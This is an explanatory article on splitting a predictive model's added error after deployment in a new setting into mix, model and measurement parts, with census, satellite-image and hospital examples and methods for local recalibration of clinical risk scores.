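# Splitting an AI system's error after a move to a new setting, and recalibrating it on local data

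## The three parts of a model's error, and what local recalibration means

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case, such as a patient's age and blood test results, to predict something its users do not yet know. Developers fit the model to past cases, test it on other cases from the same source and report the error. The error is often larger when the model is used elsewhere. A hospital in another region has different patients and scales, and may define diabetes in another way. Any of these differences can increase the error observed at the new hospital, and the right repair depends on the cause. For example, replacing the scales will not correct an error caused by the definition of diabetes.

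The *home setting* is where the developers built and tested the model, and the *new setting* is where people now use it. The *model part* of the error is what remains on like-for-like cases when staff record inputs and outcomes correctly. The *measurement part* is the error that arises when people record, label or grade outcomes wrongly, or by a different definition.

The *input part* covers changes in the input mix and input error. The *input mix* is how often each kind of case occurs in a setting. A model that errs more often on old people than on young people will err more in a town with many pensioners, even if every record there is accurate. *Input error* is the difference between the value the model receives and the true value, such as when a scale reads two kilograms too high. A hospital can have a changed mix without input error, or the reverse, because the mix describes the whole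 population while input error occurs in individual records.

*Irreducible noise* is the variation in the outcome that no model could predict from the given inputs. For example, two patients with identical inputs may fare differently. The model part of the error cannot be smaller than this noise. Adding an input, such as a new blood test, can make some of the noise predictable.

Similar lists exist in several fields. For computer simulations, the US National Academies separate input uncertainty from "model discrepancy", the gap between model and reality that remains even at the best input settings. In medicine, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* is a guideline for models built or tested across several hospitals or similar groups. It traces differences in performance to case mix and to "predictor effects", the strength of the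 link between an input and the outcome. Its reasons why predictor effects might differ include differences in equipment, cut-off points, local treatment and the definition of the disease. A link may therefore seem weaker in a new hospital because of input error or the measurement part, even if the biology is unchanged.

### One prediction, taken apart

For a single case, the gap between the recorded outcome and the prediction splits exactly:

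recorded outcome − prediction = (recorded outcome − true outcome) + (true outcome − prediction from true inputs) + (prediction from true inputs − prediction from recorded inputs)

The three brackets are M, F and I, for measurement, model and input error. The equation needs no assumptions, because the true outcome and the prediction from true inputs are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. For example, a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The patient stays 8 days, but the clerk records 9. The model would have predicted 6 days from the patient's true data, but it predicts 5 from the data actually entered. The visible gap is then 4 days, with M = 1, F = 2 and I = 1. If the clerk had recorded 7 days and the model had predicted 7 from the entered data, the visible gap would have been zero, with M = −1, F = 2 and I = −1.

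This equation doesn't include the input mix because it describes a single case, and the mix enters only when we average over many cases. F contains both the irreducible noise (the true outcome minus the average outcome of all cases with those inputs) and the fault that a better model could remove (that average minus the prediction).

Averaging also brings a complication. The usual summary for numerical predictions is the mean squared error, and squaring a sum creates cross terms:

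mean of (M + F + I)² = mean of M² + mean of F² + mean of I² + 2 × (mean of MF + mean of MI + mean of FI)

The mean of a product such as MF equals the covariance of the two parts plus the product of their means. All three cross terms vanish if the parts are uncorrelated and at most one has a non-zero mean. Otherwise, the total is a sum of three separate terms only if the cross terms happen to cancel. This condition is strict. If clerks overcount stays by one day on average and faulty inputs lower the predictions by one day on average, the cross term adds 2 to the mean squared error, which can't be attributed to either fault alone. Correlation is just as common, since the patients whose data are hardest to collect are often also the hardest to predict.

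### A worked example with easy and hard cases

Suppose a model answers yes or no, and its cases are either easy or hard. In its original setting, 80% of cases are easy, and the model errs on 5% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, so its error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. In the new setting, only 50% of cases are easy, and the model errs on 7% of easy cases and 26% of hard ones, so its true error rate is 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 26% = 16.5%. Inputs are accurate in both settings. Labels are accurate in the original setting, but in the new one clerks enter the wrong label in 4% of cases, independently of the model's mistakes.

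An analyst who compares predictions with those labels records an error rate of 19.18% instead of 16.5%. The recorded errors consist of wrong predictions with correct labels, which make up 16.5% × 0.96 = 15.84% of cases, and right predictions with flipped labels, which make up 83.5% × 0.04 = 3.34%.

The rise is therefore 11.18 points. One way to divide it is to change one thing at a time. With the home error rates and the new mix, the error would be 12.5%, so the mix accounts for 4.5 points. Switching to the new error rates as well raises the error to 16.5%, so the model part accounts for 4.0 points. The flipped labels add the remaining 2.68 points.

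Flips in 4% of labels add only 2.68 points because some of them land on cases the model got wrong, where the flip makes a wrong prediction look right. The squared-error formula gives the same result. For a yes/no prediction, the squared error is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so an error rate is a mean squared error. The mean of F² is 16.5 points and the mean of M² is 4. The cross term is negative, at −1.32 points, because M and F have opposite signs whenever both are non-zero. The three terms add up to 19.18 points.

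The result depends heavily on the assumption that the flips are independent of the model's mistakes. Without it, the measurement part can make a model look better or worse than it is. For example, if the clerks see the model's answer and copy it when they are unsure, the flips will tend to fall on cases the model got wrong. If all the flips fell on those cases, the recorded error would be 12.5%, four points below the true error, compared with 20.5% if they all fell on cases the model got right.

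### The order of the changes

The split above changed the mix before the model's error rates, but the data don't require that order. If the error rates change first, the error with the home mix is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 26 = 10.8%. The model part then becomes 2.8 points and the mix part 5.7. Moving the label errors to a different place in the order changes the numbers again.

| What changes first, second and third | Mix (points) | Model (points) | Measurement (points) |
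|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, model, labels | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.68 |
| Model, mix, labels | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.68 |
| Labels, mix, model | 4.14 | 3.68 | 3.36 |
| Average over all six orders | 4.888 | 3.256 | 3.036 |

Every row adds up to 11.18, but the splits in the first two rows differ by 1.2 points. Hard cases gained 30 points in share, and their error rate rose by 4 points more than that of easy cases. The difference between the splits is the product of these two changes, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it would be zero if either were absent.

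Economists met this problem long ago when they broke down wage gaps between groups. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, compares it to a result that two people can achieve only together, so asking what percentage each contributed makes no sense. He proves that step-by-step contributions depend on the order of the steps unless every interaction between the factors is zero. His remedy is to report the interaction separately. For the 8.5-point rise in true error, that gives 4.5 points for the mix alone, 2.8 for the model alone and 1.2 for the two jointly.

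Other methods divide the joint amount between the factors. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting a difference between two rates, which weights each change in the mix by the average of the two settings' rates, and each change in a rate by the average of the two mixes. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) sets it out in modern notation. For the easy and hard cases, the method gives 5.1 points for the mix and 3.4 for the model. Kitagawa also offered a version with a separate interaction term. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. It treats each factor that changed as a player and assigns it its average contribution over all possible orders of making the changes. With two factors, the result is the same as Kitagawa's.

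Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order, but it does not make 5.1 the true size of the mix effect. Picking the order that fits the decision is better. A hospital that has already installed the model cannot choose its patients, and it wants to know how much lower the error would be if the model worked as well on each kind of case as it did in its original setting. The answer is 4.0 points, which comes from changing the mix first. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same order. It first changes how often each kind of input occurs while keeping the old relation between inputs and outcome, then changes that relation under the new mix.

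They also warn against stopping at the average. In their illustration, a model that predicts hospital readmission has an accuracy of 85% in one hospital and 83% in another. Few would worry about that difference, but accuracy may have fallen far more for some subgroup of patients. Similarly, the 4.0 points of the model part are an average of a 2-point rise on easy cases and a 6-point rise on hard ones, so a hospital that mostly treats hard cases should plan on the 6-point rise. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) uses a finer split, dividing the change in inputs into a shift in baseline variables and a shift in the remaining inputs given the baseline, before considering the outcome. Having more terms helps an engineer see where to look, but each added term also increases the number of orders to choose from.

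### Calibration, discrimination and local recalibration

Many models return a probability instead of the yes or no in the example, and their predictions should then be judged on both calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients it gives a 10% risk will fall ill. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. A model can rank patients well and still give each of them twice their real risk. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUC, or c-statistic, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

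Two numbers summarise the most common calibration failures. The *calibration intercept* shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall. It is ideally 0, and a negative value means predictions are too high. The *calibration slope* shows whether predictions are spread too widely or too narrowly. It is 1 for a well-calibrated model, below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low, and above 1 when predictions are too close to the average.

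Input error changes these numbers in recognisable ways. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated 432 scenarios in which a model's inputs were measured differently where it was built and where it was tested. When the new measurements of a single input were noisier, the AUC fell from 0.75 to between 0.59 and 0.73, depending on the scenario, and the median slope dropped to between 0.25 and 0.43, meaning the predictions were far too extreme. When the new measurements were more precise, the AUC rose, but the slopes lay between 2.16 and 3.16, so more precise data also worsened the calibration. A constant shift in the readings, such as from a scale that reads heavy, made the model consistently overestimate risk but had no apparent effect on the ranking.

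These results point to a difference in input error between the settings. Input error does not harm calibration when it is the same in both settings. For example, a model fitted to self-reported weights already accounts for under-reporting, so its probabilities remain valid wherever people under-report to the same degree, but they become wrong when the weights come from an accurate scale.

*Local recalibration* means adjusting a model's outputs or coefficients to fit outcomes recorded in the new setting. The mildest form shifts all predictions up or down, stronger forms also stretch or shrink them, and the strongest re-estimate the weight of each input. Shifting or stretching predictions doesn't change how the model ranks cases, so it can correct calibration but not improve discrimination. The formulas are in the section on clinical risk scores, where doctors use them most.

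Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, tested a published model for the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes on records of 15,464 people who had attended medical examinations at Murakami Memorial Hospital. The ratio of observed to expected cases was 0.47, so the model predicted about twice the risk that occurred. After they adjusted its baseline risk to the local records, the ratio was 1.02. The reported AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.87, but this is probably a reporting error, since a new baseline cannot reorder the patients and the two confidence intervals are identical. Recalibration corrected the average prediction but barely improved overall accuracy, as measured by an index that is 0 for a forecast that gives everybody the average risk and 1 for a perfect forecast. The index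 rose from 0.02 to 0.04.

The adjustment also corrected the average without showing why it had been wrong. New cases of diabetes were less than a third as frequent in the new data as in the study behind the model (2.84 against 9.57 per 1,000 person-years). Healthier input values would have lowered the predictions too, so the gap between predicted and observed rates needs another explanation. The people may have been healthier in ways the inputs did not capture, the instruments may have given higher readings than those in the original study, or the examinations may have missed cases. The same adjustment would close the gap in all three situations, but if the examinations missed cases, the adjusted model would underestimate the true risk.

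Recalibrating on wrong labels can make a correct model wrong. If clerks flip 4% of labels at random, an outcome with true probability *p* is recorded with frequency 0.04 + 0.92*p*. When a model correctly gives a group of patients a 1% risk, the outcome will appear in about 4.92% of their records, so the model will look miscalibrated. Recalibrating on those records raises the prediction to nearly 5%, which matches the records but is about five times the patients' true risk. A new test on labels with the same kind of errors would still show an improvement.

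### Why predictions and recorded outcomes are not enough

An analyst in the new setting normally has the model's predictions and the recorded outcomes. In the worked example, these would show an error of 10.44% on easy cases, 27.92% on hard ones and 19.18% overall. These figures could result from a true error rate of 19.18% with no flips, or from a true error rate of 16.5% with a flip rate of 4%. Even if the analyst assumes that flips are equally common in both groups and independent of the model's mistakes, any flip rate from zero to 10.44% fits the figures, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 19.18%. A larger sample would give more precise estimates of the recorded error rates but would not narrow this range.

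Statistical models have the same gap. McCoy, Wooten and Peterson (2026) point out in *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* that a single error term in an ordinary regression can hold both the noise of the model and the measurement error in the outcome. Methods that split performance into a change of mix and a change in the relation between inputs and outcome have the same problem. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) compare the two settings on a shared population and note that the relation can change because of measurement errors, user behaviour or unrecorded factors. A large second term in such a split therefore combines the model part and the measurement part, and may include input error as well.

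Engineers who tune simulations to observations have studied a similar problem since Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed their framework in 2001. The framework treats an observation as the sum of the simulation's output at some parameter values, a discrepancy function for the simulation's error, and measurement noise. Leaving out the discrepancy forces a wrong model to fit the data and often biases its parameters, according to *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025). When the discrepancy is included, *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes it and the parameters as fundamentally confounded, because analysts can't separate them uniquely without assumptions about the form of the model error, and their prior assumption about the discrepancy can still affect the answer however much data they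 collect.

Zhang and colleagues add a case in which the cause itself is ambiguous. A model predicts Y as a fixed multiple of X. In one version, X causes Y, and the average of X rises between the settings. In the other, Y causes X, as a disease causes symptoms, and the average of Y rises. The model's squared error increases by exactly the same amount in both, but the increase should be attributed to the inputs in the first and to the outcome in the second. Observational data are generally not enough to determine which way the causation runs, so attributing the error correctly requires knowing how the data are generated.

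The measurement part can be estimated from *audited labels*, which experts produce by re-examining a random sample of outcomes using the home setting's definition. If they check 500 cases in the worked example and find 20 flipped labels, the flip rate is 4%, give or take 1.7 points. If the recorded rate of 19.18% is exact and the flips are independent of the model's errors, the true error rate is between roughly 15% and 18%. The same audit can test that independence, since it shows whether the flips cluster where the model was wrong. The sample must be random, because an audit only of cases where label and model disagree would miss flipped labels that match the model's wrong predictions.

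For input error, the second look can be a *repeated measurement*. If a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure twice within minutes, the difference between the readings reflects the instrument and the procedure, and the variance of that difference is twice the error variance of one reading. McCoy and colleagues explain that in the standard linear model, noise in an input shrinks its estimated effect to a fraction of the real one, equal to the input's true variance divided by the sum of its true variance and the error variance. With a true variance of 100 and an error variance of 25, the estimated effect is 80% of the real one. When all the variances are unknown and everything is normally distributed, the data alone cannot identify the model, but adding an error variance estimated from repeats or a separate calibration dataset makes it identifiable.

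Repeated measurements can miss an error that affects every reading, because two readings from the same faulty scale agree. *Inputs recorded twice by different methods* can reveal such errors. Staff measure the same patients by the home setting's procedure and by the new one, and the analyst runs the model on both sets of values. If the home procedure is accurate, the difference between the two predictions for each patient is I, which the analyst can calculate without waiting for outcomes. A change in the mix of cases is even easier to detect, because the analyst only needs to count each kind of case in the two settings, provided that the recorded inputs sort the cases correctly.

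Even with all of this, irreducible noise is still mixed with error that a better model could remove. Another model with lower error on the same accurately recorded cases proves that at least the difference was removable. If no other model does better, the remaining error may be noise, or the models may all share the same flaw.

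## An employment model moved from one US state to another

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), their method for splitting a model's added error, on US census data. Their main example is a model that predicts from a census record whether a person has a job. Trained on records from West Virginia, it was right for 70% of West Virginians outside the training data but only 61% of people in Maryland. In their scenario, an analyst has enough Maryland records with known employment status to test a model but too few to train a new one. More records cost money, so the analyst wants to know what caused the drop before paying for a repair.

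### Comparing the kinds of people that both states have

To find out whether the model does worse on the same kind of person, an analyst needs its error rate for that kind of person in both states. If Maryland has a group that West Virginia lacks, there is no West Virginian error rate to compare. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the states on a *shared population*, which contains only kinds of people that live in both.

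Let p(x) be the share of people in the home setting who have the inputs x, and q(x) their share in the new setting. Their share in the shared population is then

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where ∝ means that the analyst scales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula gives zero to any kind of person missing from either setting. When a kind is common in one setting and rare in the other, its value before scaling is close to the smaller of the two shares. If both settings have the same mix, the shared population has that mix too.

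An invented example with three kinds of people shows how this works:

| Kind of person | Share, home | Share, new | Share, shared population | Error rate, home | Error rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 0% | 50% | 0% | none | 50% |

The formula gives 0.75 × 0.25 / 1 = 0.1875 for kind A and 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.125 for kind B. Scaling these to sum to 100% gives 60% and 40%.

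The model's overall error is 15% at home and 38.75% in the new setting. On the shared population, it would be 18% with the home error rates and 25% with the new ones. The rise can then be split into three steps:

new error − home error = (shared population at home rates − home error) + (shared population at new rates − shared population at home rates) + (new error − shared population at new rates)

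In the example, this is 3 + 7 + 13.75 = 23.75 points. The 3 points are the *harder-mix term*, which is positive because the shared population has more of the difficult kind B than the home setting. The 7 points are the *changed-relation term*, which reflects only the change in error rates because it compares identical mixes of people. The 13.75 points are the *unfamiliar-cases term*, which comes mostly from kind C.

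The repair depends on which term is large. When the harder-mix term is large, the West Virginian records already include the people the model gets wrong, so the analyst can give those records more weight and refit the model. When the changed-relation term is large, reweighting helps little because the relation between inputs and employment in the old records does not hold in Maryland. The analyst must either label enough Maryland records to train a new model or find an extra input that explains why similar people have different employment outcomes in the two states. When the unfamiliar-cases term is large, the analyst needs to survey people in Maryland from the groups that were rare or absent in West Virginia.

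Cai and colleagues warn that the split between the two mix terms is partly arbitrary. The harder-mix term uses the home error rates and the unfamiliar-cases term uses the new ones, so the size of each term depends on the order of the changes, as it did for the easy and hard cases.

### How a classifier supplies the weights

The shared population is defined only by a formula, so the analyst cannot draw a sample from it and instead reweights the existing records. The analyst pools the records from both states and trains a classifier to predict, from the inputs alone, which state each record comes from. If both states supply equally many records, the probability that a person with inputs x comes from Maryland is q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Multiplying this by the West Virginian share p(x) gives the formula for the shared population. The analyst therefore weights each West Virginian record by its predicted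 probability of coming from Maryland, and each Maryland record by its predicted probability of coming from West Virginia. A record that the classifier places in its own state with near certainty gets a weight near zero.

In the invented example, a perfect classifier would give people of kind A a 25% chance of coming from the new setting and people of kind B a 50% chance. Multiplying the home shares of 75% and 25% by these weights gives 0.1875 and 0.125, the same figures as before.

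Usually one setting supplies more records than the other, which pulls the classifier's probabilities towards it. The weights need a correction for this. If π(x) is the classifier's probability that a record comes from the new setting, and α is the new setting's share of the pooled records, the weight of a home record is

π(x) / ((1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)))

For a record from the new setting, the numerator is 1 − π(x) and the denominator stays the same.

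The classifier uses only the inputs, so the analyst needs employment data only later, to average the weighted errors. Cai and colleagues set no minimum number of labelled records, but the standard error gives a rough guide. With 500 labelled people, an accuracy of about 61% has a standard error of 2.2 points, and reducing it to one point takes about 2,400 people. Uneven weights increase both the standard error and the number of people needed. With 500 Maryland records, a changed-relation term of 6 points would probably be distinguishable from chance, but one of 3 points would not.

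The method also assumes that the two settings overlap. If the classifier can always identify which setting a case came from, there is no shared population and the split is invalid. The analyst should check the overlap and the classifier's calibration. The method compares only two settings at a time, and it can split only errors that are averages over cases, so it cannot split the error of the worst-off subgroup.

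Other formulas for the shared population give somewhat different numbers. Taking the smaller of p(x) and q(x) would give kinds A and B equal shares in the example, making the changed-relation term 7.5 points instead of 7. Another formula keeps only the kinds whose shares in the two settings are similar enough, and weights them by the sum of their shares. Kind A is three times as common at home as in the new setting, so a cut-off at a factor of four keeps it and gives 6.7 points, while a cut-off at a factor of two drops it and gives 10. Cai and colleagues repeated their census experiments with these alternatives and got broadly similar results, except with the cut-off. They advise against using a cut-off because the result depends on where the analyst sets it.

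### What the census experiments found

Cai and colleagues created the drop in Maryland themselves by leaving education out of the model's inputs, so they knew its cause. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. Two people with identical records could therefore have different chances of having a job depending on their state.

They also ran two experiments on age. In one, they trained the model only on people aged up to 25, most of whom are still in school and whose employment should be easier to predict. In the other, they trained it on people of all ages but with too many young people, as might happen if interviewers worked near a college campus. They then tested both models on the general population. The table gives each term in percentage points, with its standard error in brackets, and the model's accuracy in the new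 setting before and after a repair.

| Experiment | Harder mix | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, no education data | 0.78 (0.66) | 6.29 (0.97) | 1.35 (0.68) | 61% to 70%, with education added |
| Trained only on people up to 25 | 0.23 (0.38) | −0.01 (0.43) | 17.21 (0.33) | 66% to 73%, with more records from all ages |
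| Trained on too many people up to 25 | 2.03 (0.79) | 0.27 (0.97) | 5.15 (0.64) | 69% to 80%, with reweighted records |

In all three experiments, the largest term matches the kind of change the researchers made. In Maryland, the changed-relation term makes up three quarters of the drop, but it doesn't identify education as the missing input. An analyst would have to guess that from knowledge of the two states, then obtain the education data and test whether adding it helps. In the experiment with young people only, the classifier points to the cause more directly, because age was the most useful input for telling the two groups apart.

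The Maryland result also depends on the list of inputs. Maryland's larger number of graduates would be a change in the input mix if the list included education, but otherwise it makes the relation between inputs and employment look different. An analyst can run the split on any list, including variables that the model itself does not use, so it's worth trying several before concluding that the relation has changed.

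In the experiment with too many young people, the largest term is the unfamiliar-cases term, which is normally a reason to collect new data. Cai and colleagues reweighted the training data instead, because it included people of all ages and the harder-mix term was larger than in the experiment with young people only. Reweighting worked, but an analyst who chose a repair from the largest term alone would have paid for a survey.

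The terms also don't predict how much accuracy a repair will recover. Reweighting raised accuracy by 11 points when the drop was only about 7.5, so the new model did better on the general population than the old one did on its own training population. Collecting records from all ages recovered only 7 points of a 17-point drop. In Maryland, the 9-point gain can't all come from removing the difference between the states, because education also helps predict employment within each state.

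### Satellite images and a repair that moved the error

Cai and colleagues also used the method to find out why a well-known technique, the domain adversarial neural network (DANN), had failed to help models classify land use in newer satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, and the two sets had a different mix of world regions. Researchers had already found that models trained in the ordinary way, by minimising the average error on the training images, did much worse on the later ones, and that DANN, though designed for such changes, did no better.

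DANN trains a neural network to turn images into internal features that predict land use but contain as little information as possible about whether an image comes from the old or the new collection. This should reduce the error due to a changed mix of images. To check this, Cai and colleagues ran their split on each network's features instead of the raw images.

For the ordinary network, the harder-mix term was 2.82 points, the changed-relation term −0.04 and the unfamiliar-cases term 4.62. For DANN, they were 0.25, 5.29 and 1.49. DANN cut the harder-mix and unfamiliar-cases terms from a combined 7.44 points to 1.74, as intended, but the changed-relation term rose by 5.33 points, so the total drop shrank only from 7.40 points to 7.03.

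DANN's approach fails when the features of the two collections should differ. Suppose a region lost much of its forest between the two periods. Features that predict land use well will then be distributed differently in the old and new images. If the network has to make the distributions match, it must give some new images without forest the features of old images with forest, so the same features stand for different land uses in the two collections. A developer who checked only whether the features matched would miss this failure.

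### Why the split does not isolate the measurement part

The changed-relation term includes the measurement part as well as the model part. Suppose that in the invented example the model's true error rates are the same in both settings, 10% for kind A and 30% for kind B, but clerks in the new setting flip 10% of the labels at random. The recorded error rates there would be 18% and 34%. On the shared population, the recorded error would rise from 18% to 24.4%, giving a changed-relation term of 6.4 points even though the relation has not changed. This is close to the 6.29 points that the missing education data produced in Maryland.

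The standard repairs for a large changed-relation term would then either do harm or have no effect. New labels from the same clerks would contain the same errors. A search for a missing input might find a variable that predicts which labels the clerks flip, such as the office that processed the record, and adding it would make the model better at predicting the clerks' mistakes. This explanation is unlikely for the census experiment because both states' records come from the same dataset. Two hospitals with their own record systems might record labels differently, so the analyst would need audited labels to separate the measurement part from the model part.

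Errors in recorded inputs can affect every term of the split. If staff in the new setting record some people of kind A as kind B, the recorded mix changes. The group recorded as B now includes some people of kind A, so its error rate is likely to change too. The split would then show both a new mix and a new relation, even though only the data entry changed.

### Splitting the drop by variable

A large term shows what sort of change to look for but leaves an analyst with dozens of variables to check. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* adds a second level, which scores each variable by how well a change in it explains the pattern of the drop. These scores cover changes in the relation to the outcome and in inputs such as diagnoses, but not changes in baseline variables such as age and sex.

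To score a group of variables, the method asks what would have happened if the settings had differed only in that group. For a change in the inputs, it gives the chosen variables their new distribution and keeps the others related to them as they were at home. For a change in the outcome, it starts from the home setting's risks and revises them using only the chosen variables. It then compares the resulting change in error with the actual change in each stratum, which is a set of cases with the same inputs:

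score = 1 − mean of (hypothetical change − actual change)² / mean of (actual change)²

Suppose the error rose by 2, 4 and 12 points in three equally large strata. If a change in income alone would have raised it by 1, 4 and 11 points, income scores 1 − 2/164 = 0.99. If a change in another variable would have raised it by 12, 4 and 2 points, that variable matches the average increase of 6 but assigns the largest and smallest increases to the wrong strata, so it scores −0.22. If only the average were compared, this second explanation would get a perfect score.

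The variables can also interact, so the method uses the Shapley value to divide the scores among them. With 31 variables, this would mean scoring more than two billion groups of variables, so the researchers sampled 3,000. Many were repeats, which left only 131 different groups to evaluate.

In the first of two studies on real data, a model trained on the general patients of a large public hospital predicted who would be readmitted within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for general patients but 53% for patients with heart failure. The researchers used 3,750 records from each population, with 4 demographic variables and 16 diagnosis codes. Most of the drop came from the changed inputs. Simply comparing averages didn't help identify which inputs were responsible, because nearly every variable differed between the populations. The method gave the highest scores to two diagnosis codes, for conditions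 caused by drugs or toxins and for mental and substance use disorders in remission.

The hospital's clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The data were not enough to tell which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

The second study used a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person has public health insurance. It was right for 84% of people in Nebraska but only 66% in Louisiana. Using 3,000 records from Nebraska and 6,000 from Louisiana, the researchers traced most of the drop to a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, and income had by far the highest score. They suggest that different living costs may explain this. Different income limits for public insurance would produce the same pattern, and differences in how accurately people report their income might too. The researchers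 also list measurement error and different outcome definitions among the possible reasons for a high score.

They also tested whether the scores lead to better repairs, by revising the insurance model with the top-scoring variables and comparing the result with a revision based on a simpler ranking. The more elaborate scores helped very little in repairing this model. The largest gain in AUC was 0.007, and with some numbers of variables the simpler ranking did slightly better.

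The method doesn't require knowing which variables cause which, but it assumes that the hypothetical changes reasonably describe what happened. It also assumes that the settings overlap throughout, since it has no shared population to fall back on, and that several auxiliary models are accurate enough for the confidence intervals to hold. The researchers fitted these models on 80% of the labelled records and calculated the scores on the remaining 20%, about 1,200 people for Louisiana.

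### Testing for subgroups with a large drop

Singh and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the hierarchical method, replaced its scores with yes/no tests. Their procedure, SHIFT, first tests whether accuracy has fallen by a large amount in any sizeable subgroup. The user sets the minimum subgroup size and the largest tolerable loss in advance, so that the test does not flag trivial changes. SHIFT has separate tests for losses due to changed inputs and losses due to a changed relation between inputs and outcome.

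A search through many subgroups will find one that did badly by chance. SHIFT therefore uses one portion of the data to find the subgroup whose performance seems to have dropped most, and the other to test whether the drop is real.

If a test raises an alarm, SHIFT runs a second stage to find the variables responsible. It starts by assuming that a change in a given set of variables explains the loss, and drops that set only if the data contradict the assumption. In large samples, this discards a correct explanation at most 5% of the time, provided that it was among the candidates. In small samples, the data rule out few candidates, so many poor explanations may remain.

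Singh and colleagues' own simulations show that SHIFT still needs a lot of data, although they present it as suitable for smaller datasets. With 8,000 records from each setting, it detected changed inputs in 94% of trials but a changed relation in a subgroup in only 56%. The two rival tests detected the changed relation in 26% and 6% of trials. A hospital with 8,000 labelled cases could therefore get no alarm from SHIFT even if a model performed much worse for one of its patient groups.

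They also studied insurance, using 3,166 records from Nebraska and 12,000 from Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average, but by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data. SHIFT identified demographic variables as a possible explanation, whereas the hierarchical method had identified income. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the earlier study had treated age, sex and race as baseline variables and scored only the other 31 variables.

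Singh and colleagues then compared several repairs. Retraining the model for everyone, on all variables, raised its AUC in Louisiana from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, and only with the demographic variables, raised it to 0.748, although the confidence intervals of the two repairs overlap. Full retraining also left one subgroup with an AUC of 0.418, worse than chance, while the targeted update reached 0.664. This comparison is biased towards the targeted update, because the researchers chose that subgroup for its poor results under full retraining. The subgroup's confidence intervals are also very wide, from 0.246 to 0.592 for full retraining and from 0.468 to 0.836 for the targeted update.

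Their other study moved a readmission model from an academic hospital (7,468 records) to a public hospital that serves many poor patients (6,515 records). Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average and by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. If this subgroup was about as common at the first hospital, it accounts for the entire average drop.

The number of emergency department visits was SHIFT's leading explanation for both the changed inputs and the changed relation. Singh and colleagues suspected that the variable's definition might have changed, and found that the hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected this, the test for changed inputs no longer showed a significant loss in any subgroup. The apparent difference in patient population was therefore at least partly input error. Retraining the model on the new hospital's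 records would have fitted it to the faulty counts, and it would have needed another repair once someone corrected them.

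## Clinical risk scores recalibrated for new populations

A clinical risk score uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of an illness or complication. Doctors often treat patients whose estimate exceeds a fixed threshold, so wrong percentages can lead to wrong treatment even when the score ranks patients well. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that underestimates heart attack risk by a factor of 20. A patient whose real risk is 40% would be told it is 2% and go without preventive treatment, but the AUC, which measures only ranking, would look normal.

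The usual remedy is local recalibration, which can go as far as building a new model.

### From a new intercept to a new model

Many risk scores are logistic regressions, which work with log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 20% has −1.39 and 10% has −2.20. The model multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts the sum L into a probability:

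L = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

A local analyst can change this model in four ways, listed here from the smallest change to the largest:

| Update | New log-odds | What the analyst estimates from local data |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept | a + L | One number |
| Intercept and slope | a + bL | Two numbers |
| Refitted coefficients | c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₖxₖ | One number per input, plus an intercept |
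| New model | d₀ + d₁z₁ + … + dₘzₘ | The choice of inputs z, and all their coefficients |

The analyst chooses the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The intercept *a* shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall only if the slope *b* is fixed at 1. If the analyst fits both together, *a* also depends on the slope. Studies often report both versions of *a* under the same name.

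Re-estimating more of a score's parameters takes more data. With n patients and an event frequency of f, the standard error of a new intercept is roughly 1/√(nf(1 − f)). For 100 patients and 25 events this is 0.23, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.45. The standard error of the slope is roughly the intercept's standard error divided by the standard deviation of L, so a score that gives most patients similar predictions needs a larger sample. In *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model for falls*, Archer, Koshiaris and colleagues (2022) calculated that they would need 12,000 patients, at least 708 of them with serious falls, to estimate the slope with a confidence interval 0.2 wide.

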